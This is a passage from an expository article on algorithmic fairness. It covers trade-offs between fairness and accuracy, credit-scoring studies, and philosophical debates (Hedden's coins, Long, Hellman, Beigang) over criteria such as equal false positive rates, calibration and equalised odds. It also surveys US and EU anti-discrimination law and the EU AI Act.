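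Still, a decision-maker who does not know the outcomes can sometimes make error rates approximately equal without losing expected accuracy. With 700 places in the worked example, everyone with a score of 0.8 gets one, and the 500 people with a score of 0.6 compete for the other 200.

| | 200 places by lottery | All 200 to group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged in A, in B | 520, 180 | 400, 300 |
| FPR in A, in B | 32%, 8.7% | 20%, 16.7% |
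| FNR in A, in B | 34.7%, 68% | 46.7%, 50% |
| PPV in A, in B | 75.4%, 71.1% | 80%, 66.7% |
| PPV overall | 74.3% | 74.3% |

Giving all 200 places to group B satisfies the 0.8 to 1.2 test on all three rates without lowering the overall PPV. But it would fail a tolerance of five percentage points, because the PPVs are 13 points apart. It also means refusing everyone in group A with a score of 0.6 while accepting everyone in group B with the same score.

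### Estimating the best achievable trade-off

These studies measure how much imposing fairness worsens results compared with the rule or model the researchers started with. Sharma and colleagues instead estimate the lowest error rate any classifier could reach at each level of inequality. They need only each person's group and *soft label*, a probability of the outcome instead of a yes or no.

They estimate the best cutoff for each group on one part of the data, then estimate the resulting error rate and the gap between groups on the other part. Repeating this with different weights on fairness gives a curve of error rate against the gap. In the worked example, the curve for statistical parity is a straight line, from an error rate of 30% when selection rates differ by 40 percentage points to 34% when they are equal.

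Sharma and colleagues estimated the minimum error rate at each level of inequality and compared it with the results of several methods for training fair classifiers, using simulated data, images and income data. Most of the methods made more errors than the estimated minimum at the same level of inequality. One appeared to do better, but it calculates a theoretical bound that classifiers may not be able to reach. Even without a fairness requirement, many methods had error rates well above the minimum. Researchers who start from such a model can't tell how much of its error comes from the fairness criterion and how much from poor training.

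The accuracy of the estimated minimum depends on the soft labels, which Sharma and colleagues got from a logistic regression for the income data. If a better model could separate people to whom the regression gives the same probability, the true minimum would be lower than the estimate. Their guarantees assume accurate soft labels, although the method still worked well in their tests with these imperfect labels.

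### Credit scoring

Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, reports that improving fairness reduced accuracy only slightly in a study of 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. Of the borrowers, 15.2% defaulted within a year. A peer-reviewed version appeared in the journal *Risks*. The study measures accuracy by *AUC*, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. It measures fairness mainly by the ratio of selection rates between a disadvantaged ethnic and socioeconomic group and other applicants.

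| Model | AUC | Ratio of selection rates |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| With adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

The disparity was already large in the ordinary models, although none of them used group membership. Adversarial debiasing trains a second model to predict a person's group from the first model's output, and penalises the first model when the prediction is correct. Another method, which gives some training records more weight than others, raised the ratio to 0.85 but lowered AUC by 1.1 points.

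Alcarva concludes that the trade-off is weaker than people assume. Adversarial debiasing is both fairer and more accurate than the logistic regression, but its AUC is 2.7 points lower than the neural network's. AUC measures how well a model ranks people over the whole range of risk, so it doesn't show how many more loans would default at the lender's actual cutoff.

Other credit studies have reached different conclusions about whether better models increase disparities. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) reviews research on a large UK dataset in which machine learning improved accuracy without systematically making lending less fair. It also describes an analysis in which removing a variable and refitting the model did not necessarily restore fairness and could greatly reduce accuracy, partly because correlated variables took its place.

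Song and colleagues also found that the total cost of mistakes stayed almost constant as their method closed the age gap in TPR. The small number of borrowers under 25 probably explains much of this, since they receive fewer than 1.4% of all decisions.

### Why the findings differ

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from how researchers measure the effect of fairness constraints. In the worked example, statistical parity lowers accuracy by four percentage points but raises the number of reoffenders released by 13%. If 10% of released defendants would commit a violent crime, as assumed earlier, the 9% increase in violent crime in Broward County means about six fewer correct detentions out of 300, which would lower the PPV by about two percentage points. That is more than the loss of less than one point that Rodolfa and colleagues found, but the difference is much smaller than comparing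 9% with "negligible" suggests.

The loss of accuracy also depends on the size of the gap between groups. The most accurate rule in Broward County detained black defendants more than twice as often as white ones, so equalising the rates required changing many decisions. In 24 of Bell and colleagues' 32 combinations, base rates differed by less than 10 percentage points. Since the loss grows faster than the gap, as shown earlier, allowing a small difference in rates can also remove a large part of the loss.

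The loss of accuracy also depends on how many people are close to the cutoff. Suppose a criterion changes the decision for 10% of people, starting with those nearest to a cutoff of 0.5. Accuracy falls by half a percentage point if their probabilities are spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.55, and by two points if they are spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.7.

### When fairness appears to be free

A decision-maker with no fairness criterion to meet can still choose a rule that satisfies one, so the best rule under the criterion can't be better than the best rule overall, as long as both use the same information and the same measure of loss. Reports that meeting a criterion adds no loss, or even reduces it, are compatible with this theorem for several reasons.

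Sometimes more than one rule is best. In the 700-place example, the choice among the people competing for the last places doesn't affect expected accuracy, because they all have the same probability. When probabilities are spread smoothly, exact ties are rare, but swapping people with nearly equal probabilities lowers expected accuracy very little.

More often, the original model was not the best one. Suppose the lender in the worked example uses a score that is correct for group A but 0.2 too low for everyone in group B. With a cutoff of 0.5, it lends to 70% of group A and only 10% of group B. Lowering group B's cutoff to 0.3 adds the 200 people whose true probability is 0.6. This narrows the gap in selection rates from 60 to 40 percentage points and avoids 40 expected mistakes, because it corrects for the error in the score. Closing the remaining 40 points would add 80 mistakes.

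The same applies to Alcarva's comparison with the logistic regression, and possibly to the work by Wick and colleagues that Bell and colleagues cite as improving fairness and accuracy together. In both cases, the starting model may have had room for improvement unrelated to fairness.

Chance can also make an adjustment look beneficial. When Rodolfa and colleagues adjusted many models for one period in Kansas, PPV fell by an average of 0.06 percentage points, but the standard deviation of the change across models was 0.87 points. A researcher who looked only at a model whose PPV rose could conclude that the adjustment had improved its accuracy. Testing the same adjustment on later periods, as Rodolfa and colleagues did, makes this mistake less likely.

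## Moral and legal arguments over which criterion should govern

Losing accuracy to meet a criterion is justified only if meeting it makes decisions fairer. If unequal false positive rates are unfair to nobody, a court has no reason to release even one more reoffender to equalise them. One of the best-known arguments that fairness does not require most of the criteria uses an example about coins instead of defendants.

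### Hedden's coins and rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden examines eleven criteria that people have proposed as necessary for a fair predictor. They include calibration by group, the two balance conditions, statistical parity, and equal FPR, FNR and PPV. His argument has three premises:

1. If a criterion is necessary for fairness, no perfectly fair predictor can violate it.
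2. A certain predictor of coin tosses is perfectly fair.
3. That predictor can violate every criterion on the list except calibration by group.

It follows that none of the other ten is necessary.

In Hedden's case, each person receives a coin at random and then goes at random to one of two rooms. Every coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The predictor uses this number as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It does not use the room, the label is not a proxy for the room, and no other method can be expected to predict as well. Hedden asks only whether the predictor is unfair to people because of their group, and he finds nothing in the case that could make it unfair in this way.

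The third premise follows from arithmetic. Suppose there are 20 people in each room, and the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels predict. In Room 1, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75, and 9 of those coins land heads. The other 8 people have coins labelled 0.125, and 1 of those lands heads. In Room 2, 10 people have coins labelled 0.6, and 6 of those land heads. The other 10 have coins labelled 0.4, and 4 of those land heads.

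| | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Average score, coins that land heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score, coins that land tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| FPR | 30% | 40% |
| FNR | 10% | 40% |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |
| FOR | 12.5% | 40% |
| Overall error rate | 20% | 40% |

The two remaining criteria, which compare the ratio of FPR to FNR and the ratio of predicted heads to actual heads, also fail. The rates differ because the coins in Room 1 are easier to predict. The impossibility theorems don't explain the failures, because the base rates are equal.

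Calibration holds however the coins are distributed, because the labels are the true probabilities. Base rate tracking follows from calibration, so it holds too. The example therefore cannot test whether calibration is necessary. Hedden argues separately that if the same score went with different probabilities in two groups, anyone using the score would have to interpret it differently depending on the person's group, though he says only that calibration is "perhaps" necessary. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, doubts even that. He argues that in ordinary hiring we do not treat a lack of calibration as proof of unfair bias, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different.

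Hedden accepts that a room is not much like a race. Nobody has oppressed people for being in Room 1, and the room has no effect on how a coin lands. But he replies that one counterexample is enough to show that a criterion is not necessary. He also describes a second version in which people's features come from an unjust society, and chance decides only which room they enter. People may then have got their features unfairly, but the predictor is still not unfair to anyone because of their room.

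Hedden's argument is about predictions, and he does not defend a single cutoff for decisions. He also allows that a violated criterion can be evidence of unfairness. He compares a predictor to a congestion charge that falls hardest on poor drivers. A city could keep the charge and cut poor people's taxes. A government could likewise keep an accurate score and address injustice elsewhere, for example through reparations, criminal justice reform or different risk thresholds for different groups. A supporter of equalised odds for decisions could therefore accept his whole argument.

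### Where the replies disagree

The third premise is open to question because people are assigned to rooms at random. If 40 people are divided at random between two rooms of 20, the chance of the exact split in the table is about 1 in 138 billion. However, less extreme splits are common, and they also produce unequal rates. A defender of equal error rates could also argue that expected rates should be calculated before the draw, when everyone is equally likely to enter either room and each rate has the same expected value in both. Hedden states the criteria in terms of expected rates but calculates them after people have entered their rooms. But nobody is assigned a race by lottery, so a criterion that applied only to expected rates before such a draw would be of no use to ProPublica.

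A second group of replies challenges the idea that predictions can be fair or unfair. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) argues that only decision systems can properly be called fair or unfair, because only decisions affect people's lives. This rejects the second premise, since the coin predictor would be neither fair nor unfair. Hedden answers that if predictions cannot be unfair, then no criterion for predictions can be necessary for fairness, which is close to what he set out to prove. He adds that even if we paid people according to their predictions and tosses, there would still be no unfairness between the rooms.

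The philosopher Fabian Beigang takes a middle position, arguing that predictions and allocations can both be unfair, but in different ways. Predictions are meant to be accurate, so they are unfair if they contain systematic errors about one group. Allocations distribute something good or bad, so their fairness depends on principles of distributive justice. On this view, Hedden's premises can all be true without settling whether an allocation is fair. In the worked example, the scores are correct for both groups, so nobody can complain about the predictions. Whether a bank should lend to 70% of group A and 30% of group B is a separate question about allocation, and the answer to such questions may differ for loans, jail cells and hospital beds.

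In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) accept all three premises but reject the step from coins to people. They distinguish finding a probability by tossing the same coin a thousand times from finding it by tossing a thousand similar coins once each. A label on a coin describes that coin alone. But a court cannot release the same defendant a thousand times, so COMPAS has to rely on what other defendants did. They argue that even if a criterion is unnecessary for predictions based on a person's own record, it might be necessary for those based on other people's.

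They argue that the difference matters morally because people have a claim to be treated as individuals. One car insurer might set a driver's premium using only her own past driving, while another uses the accident records of people of her age and sex, for whose driving she is not responsible. They say the second practice needs a justification that the first does not. The claim can be outweighed, as when a doctor uses statistics about a patient's race to choose the treatment most likely to save the patient's life. They suggest that in other cases using group data might be fair only if the harm from mistakes is proportionate across groups, and that equalised odds might make it proportionate.

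That last step is the weakest, because equalised odds does not stop a court from judging people by what others did. In the worked example, it adds another way of doing so, since the court releases defendants with a 60% risk if they belong to group A and detains them if they belong to group B. Someone who objects to being treated as a member of a category has more to object to under this rule than under a single cutoff. The philosopher Frederick Schauer's doubt about the distinction itself is also hard to dismiss. An insurer treats a driver's past accidents as a sign of future ones partly because it has seen this pattern in other drivers. Viganò and colleagues answer that a prediction based only on one person's history is at least conceivable. They claim only that Hedden has not ruled out the other criteria for tools like COMPAS, which is correct, but they give little reason to think that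 any of those criteria is required.

Narayanan (2026), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, rejects the question that Hedden and these critics try to answer. He argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people, so we have to examine the organisation that uses it and the politics around it. The worked example partly supports him, because the same flags and error rates have opposite effects depending on whether a flag means jail or a loan. But once we know what a flag does, the statistics still matter because they show how many people are harmed.

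### Long's case against equal false positive rates

Hedden's argument covers many criteria. Robert Long, also a philosopher, focuses on equal FPRs, the criterion behind ProPublica's complaint. In *Fairness in machine learning*, he argues that unequal FPRs are not even slightly unfair in themselves.

His main example is an instructor who marks papers from two discussion sections. In Section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In Section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The instructor gives 10 Bs in Section 1 and 20 in Section 2, and in both sections one in five of those Bs should have been an A. So 2 of the 20 A papers in Section 1 wrongly get a B (10%), compared with 4 of the 10 in Section 2 (40%). Filbert, who wrote one of those four papers, complains that students who deserved an A were four times as likely to get the wrong grade in his section as in Section 1.

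Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1, because the instructor would have marked his paper by the same standard there. Long argues that if a gap gives people no reason to prefer being in the other group, they have no complaint about it, and so it is not unfair. He adds that if the instructor had marked Section 1 more harshly, giving 12 Bs of which 3 were wrong, Section 1's FPR would still be only 15%. Filbert would then have a reason to prefer Section 2, even though Section 2's FPR is higher.

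Long does not mention that the numbers imply an A is wrong 10% of the time in Section 1 and 40% of the time in Section 2, so the grades have equal PPV but not equal FOR. His point still holds if the instructor has a finer impression of each paper and uses the same cutoff for both sections. The worked example has this structure. A harmless defendant in group A with a score of 0.6 is flagged, and he would still be flagged if he were in group B *with the same score*.

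Long's second argument is that equalising the FPR leads to bad decisions in other settings. Suppose a government uses COMPAS to give money to people at high risk of rearrest. Equalising the FPR would mean raising the cutoff for black people, so some white people would get money while equally risky black people did not. Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues designed for benefits, would have the same effect. In Long's view, equal FPR seems right for bail only because the group with the higher base rate is also the disadvantaged one. A defender can answer that the criterion should apply only to burdens, since a false positive in this programme is a windfall. But then the justification has to come from the harm of detention, which a court can take into account directly when it sets the cutoff.

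Long also tries to explain why equal FPR seems attractive. Suppose the organiser of a caving trip knows that 150 people are all short enough to go, but has only 120 places. A fair lottery would give each person, man or woman, the same one-in-five chance of being left behind. Equal FPR seems to apply the same principle to harmless defendants. But a judge, unlike the organiser, does not know who is harmless, and so can equalise harmless people's chances only by treating equally risky people differently.

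He accepts that the FPR can matter indirectly. If a community already has many harmless members in jail, detaining one more may further harm its families and businesses. That extra harm would justify a higher cutoff for its members, but the right cutoff would rarely be the one that makes the rates equal.

### Hellman's error ratios

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman views error rates more favourably in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). She argues that equal predictive value bears on how confident a decision-maker should be, but what to do also depends on the harm of each kind of mistake. A juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should acquit John in a criminal trial and find him liable in a civil one. Since fairness is mostly about how people are treated, Hellman concludes that equal predictive value is poorly suited to measuring it.

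Long's work contains a good answer to this part of the argument. As the earlier example of a miscalibrated score showed, a mistaken belief about a group can lead to a stricter standard for its members.

Hellman's own measure is the ratio of the FPR to the FNR, which she thinks should be similar across groups. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A legal system that applied that ratio to white defendants and a harsher one to black defendants would be treating the two races differently, just as if it required less proof to convict black defendants. For COMPAS, the ratio of FPR to FNR was about 1.6 for black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, which looks like this kind of double standard.

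She then explains that this appearance is misleading because a ratio calculated over a whole group depends on who is in it. A court using its usual standard of proof would produce a very different ratio if police arrested the first hundred people they met than if the arrests were well founded. In the worked example, a single cutoff of 0.5, which treats the two mistakes as equally bad for everybody, gives a ratio of 3 in group A and one third in group B. The equalised-odds rule with the fewest flags gives the same ratio in both groups (0.43), although it requires a higher probability to flag someone in group A. Comparing the ratios therefore doesn't reveal whether both groups are held to the same standard.

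Hellman accepts that unequal error ratios do not make a tool unfair. She argues that they are a reason to check the data more closely, especially for a group that has suffered discrimination, because they show how much the difference in base rates affects people. This claim is modest and plausible, but in most cases the difference in base rates is already a reason to check the data. A large gap in error ratios can also come from differences in how predictable people are, as in Hedden's rooms.

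Hellman also answers the argument that detaining dangerous members of a minority benefits their likely victims, who often belong to the same minority. In her example, an exam gives 22 of 38 well-prepared men a C and 20 of 34 badly prepared women an A. Men who never took the exam might gain, because they face less competition for jobs from the men it underrated. She says this would not make the exam fair to the men who took it. The example shows that a benefit to one person does not cancel an unfairness to another, but not that the exam was unfair in the first place. Hellman herself says that unequal ratios cannot show that.

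### Why the reason for unequal base rates matters

Long's argument depends on what stays the same when we imagine a person in the other group. Filbert's paper would be the same if he were in Section 1. But a black defendant who had grown up white might have had different schools, different police and a shorter record, and so a different score. The strength of his complaint about a false positive depends on where the difference between the groups comes from.

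Suppose first that Y is a disease, group A is older than group B, and older people get the disease more often. A healthy person in group A is more likely to get a false alarm than a healthy person in group B, and a false alarm may be frightening and expensive. He can ask for a more accurate test or better care after a positive result, but nobody has wronged him by estimating his risk correctly.

Now suppose that Y is arrest and that the gap in base rates is entirely label bias. In each group 800 people commit an offence, but police arrest 600 of them in group A and 400 in group B, which gives the recorded base rates of the worked example. A flagged person in group A can now object that the score measures police activity as well as his own conduct. This is a reason to use a better outcome measure, but equalising the recorded FPR would be a poor remedy. The 400 people in group A with Y = 0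 include 200 offenders whom the police never caught, and the 600 in group B include 400 such offenders, so the recorded FPR does not measure how the court treats innocent people in either group.

The third possibility is that the difference in behaviour is real but comes from injustice. Hellman gives the example of a score that uses education, where black defendants left school early because their schools were worse. Suppose a bad school raised one man's true probability of reoffending from 0.4 to 0.6, and he does not reoffend. The court detains him at a cutoff of 0.5, but it would have released him if he had gone to a better school. He therefore has a reason to wish he had been born into the other group, and Long's first premise is false in his case. His score is accurate, but he can object that the court uses the effects of an earlier wrong as a reason to burden him again. Hellman calls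 this *compounding injustice*.

Equal FPR fits this complaint better than the others, but only roughly. Group-specific cutoffs would also help members of group A who went to good schools, and would do nothing for someone in group B who went to a bad one. Hellman describes a parole board that holds inmates longer because they were abused as children and are therefore more likely to reoffend. Such an inmate could object even if he later reoffends, but equal FPR counts only people who don't. A potential victim, however, can reasonably object to facing a greater risk because of a wrong that somebody else did. Releasing people who pose a real danger is also a poor way to compensate them if better schools, money or help after release would do more.

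Hellman endorses a proposal by Sandra Mayson, another legal scholar, to change what happens to people who are flagged. If a high score led to support instead of jail, a higher FPR would matter much less. Hellman also recommends improving accuracy, including by letting a tool use race to interpret other facts, since a more accurate tool produces fewer false positives and false negatives.

### Comparing matched people

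Beigang (2023), in *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, and in the doctoral thesis *Causal models and algorithmic fairness*, applies equalised odds and predictive parity to matched people instead of to whole groups, and argues that this removes the conflict between the two criteria. *Matching* is a method from causal inference that selects members of two groups who have similar values for the features that matter.

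The worked example gives people's true probabilities but not their features, so we match on the probabilities. At each score, we keep equal numbers from the two groups, which leaves the same 600 people per group as Canetti and colleagues' second deferral method. The table compares the single cutoff with the equalised-odds rule that flags the fewest people, counting only the matched people.

| Matched people only | Single cutoff: A, B | Equalised-odds rule: A, B |
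|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
| FPR | 33.3%, 33.3% | 6.7%, 37.8% |
| FNR | 33.3%, 33.3% | 73.3%, 30.4% |
| PPV | 66.7%, 66.7% | 80%, 64.8% |

The single cutoff now satisfies both criteria, so they no longer conflict. But the rule designed to satisfy ordinary equalised odds fails the matched comparison badly, because it treats equally risky people in the two groups differently. Matching on the true probability therefore resolves the conflict largely in favour of those who want one cutoff. Someone who objected to the original gap in false positive rates may feel that the method has removed their evidence, because 100 of the 200 harmless people flagged in group A have no match in group B and drop out of the comparison.

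Hedden's rooms are a more extreme case, because no coin in Room 1 has the same label as any coin in Room 2. Exact matching therefore leaves nobody to compare across the rooms, so neither his fair predictor nor an unfair one could violate the matched criteria.

The result also depends on which features are matched. Men and women matched on criminal record, for example, would still have different base rates, so the impossibility theorems would still apply. Matching on every feature that affects the outcome would avoid this, but if one of those features is having attended a bad school, matching on it means treating the effect of an injustice as a legitimate difference. In *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility*, Honenberger, Ola and colleagues set out to test Beigang's claim on data, where people rarely match exactly.

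### American law

No American statute requires courts, employers or lenders to adopt calibration or equalised odds. Discrimination claims depend on whether a decision-maker treated people differently because of a protected trait (*disparate treatment*) or, in some cases, whether a neutral practice disadvantaged a group without enough justification (*disparate impact*).

The constitutional guarantee of equal protection binds governments, including courts that use risk scores. A government that classifies people by race must normally pass *strict scrutiny*, which requires it to show a compelling interest and a close fit between that interest and the classification. Hellman concludes that separate cutoffs for black and white defendants would trigger this test and probably fail it. The Supreme Court has since made racial classifications harder to defend by ruling against race-conscious university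 admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023). Classifications by sex face a somewhat less demanding test.

Whether a tool may use race as an *input* is less settled. Housing stability, for example, might predict reoffending better for white defendants than for black ones. Hellman argues that a tool could count it only for white defendants without treating the races unequally, because the tool would assess everyone using facts relevant to them. She points out that courts do not apply strict scrutiny to some racial classifications, such as the collection of racial data in the census. Her argument predates the 2023 ruling, so it is a weaker guide to what a court would do now.

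Hellman also argues that designers may aim for equal error ratios, since a policy is not disparate treatment just because its racial effects are foreseeable. But the most accurate way to equalise error rates is usually to set a separate cutoff for each group, which is the method the Constitution is most likely to forbid.

Employment law is more explicit. Since 1991, section 703(l) of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has prohibited employers from adjusting the scores of employment-related tests, or using different cutoff scores, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If the groups in the worked example were races and a flag meant passing a hiring test, using cutoffs of 0.6 and 0.4 would be illegal.

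The single cutoff could be illegal too. Under section 703(k), an employer whose practice has a disparate impact must show that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the employer can lose if it refuses to adopt an effective alternative with less impact. The single cutoff's selection-rate ratio is 43%, far below the 80% threshold in federal guidelines, but *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* stresses that this threshold is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination. Employers also cannot discard a test just because they dislike its results. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out a promotion exam because too few minority firefighters did well, without strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

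Federal enforcement has changed more than the employment statute has. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 required agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. That December, the Department of Justice removed disparate-impact provisions from its rules for organisations it funds. Workers can still sue under section 703(k), which an executive order cannot repeal.

In lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination by race, sex and other traits in any part of a credit transaction, so a lender cannot ordinarily set separate cutoffs by race. The Act has no equivalent of section 703(k). Regulators had long interpreted it as covering disparate impact anyway, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in November 2025 to abandon that interpretation. Mortgages also fall under the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair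 Housing Act covers disparate impact, but warned that a statistical disparity alone is not enough to prove a violation.

### European law

EU directives on race and employment make a similar distinction. They prohibit direct discrimination and indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral criterion puts a group at a particular disadvantage. A decision-maker can justify indirect discrimination by showing that the criterion is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. A bank with a single cutoff would therefore have to defend its score if one ethnic group received far fewer loans. Separate cutoffs for ethnic groups would be direct discrimination unless they fell under the limited exceptions for positive action.

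Using a protected trait can be unlawful even when it makes predictions more accurate. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different premiums on the basis of reliable statistics. A score that is calibrated only if it uses sex as an input can therefore be unlawful in the EU in a setting where an American court might allow it.

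The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) adds duties for developers and users of "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for hiring, credit scoring and predicting reoffending. Article 10 requires developers to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. It allows them to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, subject to safeguards. Article 10 does not specify a statistical criterion, so developers still have to decide whether unequal FPRs count as a bias they must correct. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for such systems to December 2027 at the latest.

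A prohibition in Article 5 of the Act, in force since February 2025, comes close to the claim that Viganò and colleagues defend. It bans systems that assess a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits, but exempts tools that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. A score built from criminal records and used by a judge might qualify for that exemption, even though its probabilities come from what other defendants did.
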